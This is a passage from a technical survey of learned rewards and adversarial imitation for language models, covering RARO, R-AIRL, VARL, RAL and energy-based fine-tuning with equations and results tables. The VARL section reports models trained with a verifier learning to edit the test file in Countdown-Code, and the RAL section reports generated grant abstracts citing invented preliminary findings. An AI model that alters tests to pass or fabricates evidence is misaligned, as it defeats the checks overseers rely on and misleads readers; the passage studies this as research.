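$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla r]\Big).$$

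This is the maximum entropy gradient, with a pretrained model in place of the uniform distribution.

Once the policy writes like the expert, a critic that sees one answer at a time can do no better than chance at telling their answers apart, which makes the reward noisy. RARO's critic therefore compares a policy answer with an expert answer to the same question. It may declare a tie, which gives the policy and the critic a partial reward each. A single language model plays both roles. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, the full method reached 41.3% accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 36.9% without the pairwise comparison, 38.6% without ties, and 35.4% without the store of old answers on which the critic also trains.

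Cai and colleagues also trained models with a verifier (RLVR) for comparison. In a puzzle where the goal is to combine four given numbers into an expression equal to 24, RARO reached 54.4%, SFT 40.7% and RLVR 57.7%. On DeepMath, RARO was seven to ten points below RLVR at every model size, but it beat all the other methods without a verifier. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's poems won 25% of comparisons with the expert's poems after RARO training and 5.9% after SFT.

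*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which scores the reasoning itself. Its critic is a token classifier whose output $D$ gives AIRL's reward, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$. The positive examples are expert traces and policy traces that end in the expert's answer. The negative examples are the remaining policy traces, along with expert traces that have been given deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a flipped sign.

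The best version of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and scored one to five points below training with a verifier in all nine. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% with R-AIRL, 70.1% with SFT and 89.0% with the verifier. The critic worked best when it scored only the end of the trace. When it scored every token, the same model fell to 38.4%. On problems with a single correct answer, checking agreement with the expert's answer is nearly the same as using a verifier, so these results are little evidence of how R-AIRL would do on tasks where good answers differ.

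This critic remains useful after training, unlike GAIL's discriminator. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of 16 samples improved on a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The critic can also locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For Llama3.1-8B, the sharpest drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

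### Multiplying the discriminator by a verifier

VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, is for tasks where a verifier exists but misses something. Its discriminator sees features $\phi(y)$ of an answer, which can be the answer without its reasoning or a summary of it. The reward is $D(\phi(y),x)$ if the answer passes the verifier, and zero otherwise. Its expected value splits into two factors:

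$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf 1\{y\text{ passes}\}\,D(\phi(y),x)\big]=\alpha(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[D(\phi(y),x)\mid y\text{ passes}\big],$$

where $\alpha(\pi)$ is the pass rate. (The paper writes the second factor as an average over all the policy's outputs, but the identity needs an average over those that pass.)

The second factor measures how closely the correct answers resemble human ones. Let $p$ be the distribution of features among the policy's correct answers and $q$ the distribution among human answers. With an ideal discriminator, the factor is

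$$\sum_z p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)+q(z)}=\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(p(z)-q(z))^2}{p(z)+q(z)}.$$

The last sum is the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, up to a constant. But by the rule for f-divergence rewards, a small policy step on a fixed reward $D$ reduces a different divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\tfrac12(p+q))$, which is one of the two KL terms in the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The sign of the reward matters here, as it did for robots that can end their episodes early. If $\ln D$ replaced $D$, correct answers would always get a negative reward and wrong ones would get zero, so the model would maximise its reward by answering wrongly. $D$ avoids this because it is never negative. But the product can still favour a model that is correct less often. A model that passes 60% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.30, while one that passes 80% of the time with an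 average $D$ of 0.3 gets 0.24.

The paper tested VARL on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as RLVR did. RLVR tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction not to, whereas the sizes of VARL's edits closely followed those of human programmers. SFT and the discriminator alone produced small edits but hardly any gain in accuracy.
- **Writing stories.** The "verifier" was a language model that chose between a generated and a human story. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22% according to a second, stronger judge. RLVR won slightly more often, but over half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories.
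- **A flawed verifier.** In Countdown-Code, a model must write an arithmetic expression in one file but can also edit the file that tests it. RLVR learned to edit the test. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and cheated about 1% of the time, although a tenth of its demonstrations cheated.

In the last task, cheating rose briefly around the thirtieth training step and then fell. The paper attributes the fall to the discriminator, which could use cheating to identify the model's answers once it had become common among them. This requires mostly honest demonstrations. Under an ordinary KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model, cheating stayed above 96% at every strength tested. A cheating answer can reuse most of an honest answer's tokens, so the penalty differs little between the two.

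### Reference answers as the only supervision

In VARL's experiments, the discriminator alone did little to improve accuracy. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, found that a discriminator alone can be enough if it is large and training is long. In their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), the discriminator is a separate language model that reads a question and an answer and outputs one of two tokens, for "reference" or "generated". The reward is the probability of "reference". The discriminator's input leaves out the generator's reasoning, because the reference answers come without any and the difference would reveal which answers were generated. If the discriminator's accuracy rises above a threshold, training pauses its updates for a while so that it does not become too strong for the generator to learn from.

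Three of the tasks have exact answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, Countdown-Code, and deriving a molecule's formula from SMILES, a notation that writes its structure as a line of text. Bou and colleagues withheld the verifiers from RAL's training and used them to measure accuracy, in per cent:

| Task | Verifier | Verifier times judge | SFT | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
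| Multiplication | 93.8 | 92.5 | 0.5 | 86.1 (0.6 billion parameters) | 94.9 (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code | 85.8 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 71.8 (1.7 billion) | 87.8 (32 billion) |
| Molecular formulas | 67.9 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 77.3 (8 billion) | 81.6 (32 billion) |

Judge size matters most on Countdown-Code, where small judges stopped helping the generator or made it worse. This probably explains much of the disagreement with VARL, whose discriminator for this task had only 3 billion parameters, though the generators also differed.

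RAL's small leads over the verifier in the first two rows are within the margin of error, and RAL also trained for longer than the baselines. Its lead on molecular formulas is clear, probably because a judge can score a nearly correct formula above a poor one even when both are wrong. The verifier gives all wrong answers the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from a group that contains no correct answer. Plain SFT still beat every reinforcement method on this task by a wide margin. Learned rewards therefore seem to help most where the answer needs reasoning that the examples omit, which fits SFT's score of 0.5% on multiplication.

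Bou and colleagues reported the best accuracy each method reached during training on the held-out questions. Someone without a verifier could not tell when accuracy had peaked. Performance goes up and down in adversarial training, so reporting the peak may overstate the results.

They then turned to tasks that have no verifier. In one, the prompt asked for a credible research abstract but did not mention that the references were all biomedical. For comparison, they trained another generator against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They told this judge about the biomedical corpus and showed it a real abstract next to each generated one. The reward from the fixed judge kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With RAL, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and their variety returned to about its starting level. If the generator settles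 on one topic, a judge that keeps training can learn to recognise that topic, much as the crowding term in a kernel reward penalises a learner that stays in one place.

The hardest task was to write the abstract of a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health from its title. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and had to pick the generated one, so perfect imitation would fool them half the time. People with biomedical training picked wrongly 55% of the time for RAL, 44% for the same model before training, and 21 to 37% for three leading commercial models. The margin of error was nine points, so it is uncertain from these results whether training helped. The evidence is clearer from five language models used as evaluators. RAL fooled them 35% of the time, and no other method did so more than 4% of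 the time.

### Matching features without a discriminator

Energy-based fine-tuning, which Jelassi and colleagues introduced in March 2026, returns to feature matching. A frozen copy of the original model turns a context $c$ and a continuation $y$ into a feature vector $\phi_c(y)$, taken from its activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The objective is the squared gap between average features:

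$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_c\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}[\phi_c(\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E(\cdot\mid c)}[\phi_c(y)]\Big\|^2.$$

For each context, this is the squared MMD with a linear kernel on these features.

A dataset usually contains only one reference continuation per context, so the expert's average is unknown. Replacing it with the features of that single continuation adds the variance of the expert's features to the loss. This variance does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient stays the same on average. The learner samples $n$ continuations $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ and gives each the reward

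$$r_j=2\,\phi_c(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi_c(y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\phi_c(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi_c(\hat y_i).$$

It then moves $\theta$ in the direction $\frac1n\sum_j r_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_j\mid c)$, after subtracting a baseline from each $r_j$ to reduce noise. The reward is again a witness function, and its second term penalises sampled answers that are similar to each other.

Suppose the expert continues a sentence with "cat" or "dog" equally often, the model writes "cat" 90% of the time, and each word has its own feature. When the reference is "cat", the average rewards are 0.2 for "cat" and −0.2 for "dog". When the reference is "dog", they are −1.8 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog". Averaged over the two references, "cat" gets −0.8 and "dog" gets 0.8, which for each word is twice the difference between the expert's and the model's frequencies. Training with single references therefore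 moves the model, on average, towards the expert's equal mixture.

Jelassi and colleagues also rescale the features so that a few strongly correlated directions do not dominate, and they can add some of the ordinary SFT loss. The continuations are only eight tokens long. The table gives results for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy is in per cent, and COMET is an automatic score for translation quality.

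| Measure | Before training | SFT | RLVR | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, most likely answer correct | 48.4 | 48.3 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| Coding, at least one of 16 correct | 71.5 | 72.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| Log loss per token on held-out solutions | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Coding after training on raw code, one sample | 41.9 | 46.7 | | 52.4 |
| Translation, COMET | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |

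Energy-based fine-tuning had a lower log loss than SFT, which minimises that loss directly, even without the added SFT term. RLVR improved coding but more than doubled the log loss from its level before training. The accuracy advantage of energy-based fine-tuning over RLVR is less certain. When RLVR started from a fine-tuned model, it got 52.9% of single coding samples right, against 51.0% for energy-based fine-tuning.

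A fixed feature map cannot adapt to a difference it does not represent. A feature network with 7 billion parameters did no better than one with 1.5 billion. Even a network with random weights did only modestly worse, so much of the benefit may come from training on the model's own continuations with a crowding penalty, rather than from what the features represent.

### Does the judge learn style or quality?

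A judge of text can rely on irrelevant differences such as length, formatting and favourite words. Fanconi and colleagues measured how far their critic relied on formatting. When they labelled traces only by who wrote them, the critic's reward had a correlation of 0.18 with correctness and 0.28 with formatting. After they added labels for agreement with the expert's answer and the deliberately corrupted traces, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.11. The corrupted traces keep the expert's style but contain an error, so the critic can't label them correctly by style alone. In the same ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31% to 56%, and nearly all of the gain came from the agreement labels.

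Giving the discriminator the raw text of stories caused similar trouble in *Right in the Right Way*. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories rose and fell during training. Showing it only a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model, made training steadier and raised the win rate. With this approach, the designer has to decide which properties the discriminator should judge.

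Bou and colleagues argue that adversarial training can get past superficial cues on its own. Once the generator has copied the length and layout of the references, the discriminator can no longer use these cues and has to rely on deeper ones. Their results on tasks with exact answers support this, because accuracy still rose when the answer was just a number, which leaves almost no room for style. Żołna and colleagues saw the opposite with robot arms, where only irrelevant differences remained for the discriminator to use as the robot improved. The two findings are compatible because a language model can remove differences in formatting, but a robot could not change where the blocks started.

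The grant abstracts contain a difference of the second kind. The generator sees only a title, so it lacks the preliminary results that real applicants have. As training went on, its abstracts increasingly cited invented preliminary findings and built hypotheses on them, which made them more like real abstracts. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge.

### When matching the reward is easier than matching the distribution

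All these methods try to make the model's answers resemble the references. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal for most questions. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and the user needs only one of them.

Their simplest example has infinitely many questions and counts every answer as correct, so any policy earns the full reward without seeing any demonstrations. Matching a particular expert's distribution is impossible, however, because no finite set of demonstrations shows which answers that expert would prefer on the remaining questions.

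The guarantees for cloning with log loss assume a small class of policies that contains the expert's. Joshi and colleagues instead assume a small class $\mathcal R$ of possible rewards, where each reward specifies which answers are correct. This assumption is weaker if the expert is optimal. Any small class of policies yields an equally small class of rewards, by counting as correct every answer a given policy might produce. But a small class of rewards need not yield a small class of policies, because there are endless ways of choosing among the answers that one reward counts as correct.

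Maximum likelihood can then fail badly. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers, of which the true rule accepts 101 and a false rule accepts 100. The rules share only one answer, which the expert always gives. The learner chooses between two policies, each of which picks uniformly among the answers that one rule accepts. The false rule's policy gives the expert's answer probability 1/100, and the true rule's policy gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule's policy, which is correct 1% of the time, however many demonstrations there are. The failure depends on restricting the learner to a class of policies that excludes the expert's habit of repeating one answer. A flexible model would learn that habit, but it would face the earlier problem on unseen questions.

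Their own learner keeps a weight for every rule in $\mathcal R$, all starting at 1. For each question:

1. Give the answer with the largest total weight of rules that accept it.
2. See the expert's answer, without learning whether the first answer was correct.
3. Set the weight of every rule that rejects the expert's answer to zero.
4. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

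If the expert is always correct, the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes. The learner chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so step 4 never adds more weight than step 3 removes, and the total weight never exceeds $|\mathcal R|$. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the total. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many answers each rule accepts.

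This is close to Syed and Schapire's game, in which the opponent moves weight towards rewards under which the learner trails the expert. The weights need not converge on the true rule as long as they expose the learner's current weaknesses, as the judge does in adversarial training. But unlike this learner, RAL's judge penalises correct answers that the references would rarely contain. On Countdown-Code, RAL's judge could still tell generated from reference answers at the end of training, even though 88% of the generated answers were correct. Bou and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because many different expressions reach the target. In that case, the generator had matched the reward without matching the distribution of reference answers.

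For stories, the distribution of outputs is part of the goal, since readers do not want half of the stories to be ominous. Joshi and colleagues restrict their claim to questions where any good answer will do. Their algorithm is also far from practical, because it stores a weight for every possible reward. A reward model with a single 32-bit parameter has about 4.3 billion possible settings, and each additional parameter multiplies that number by 4.3 billion.
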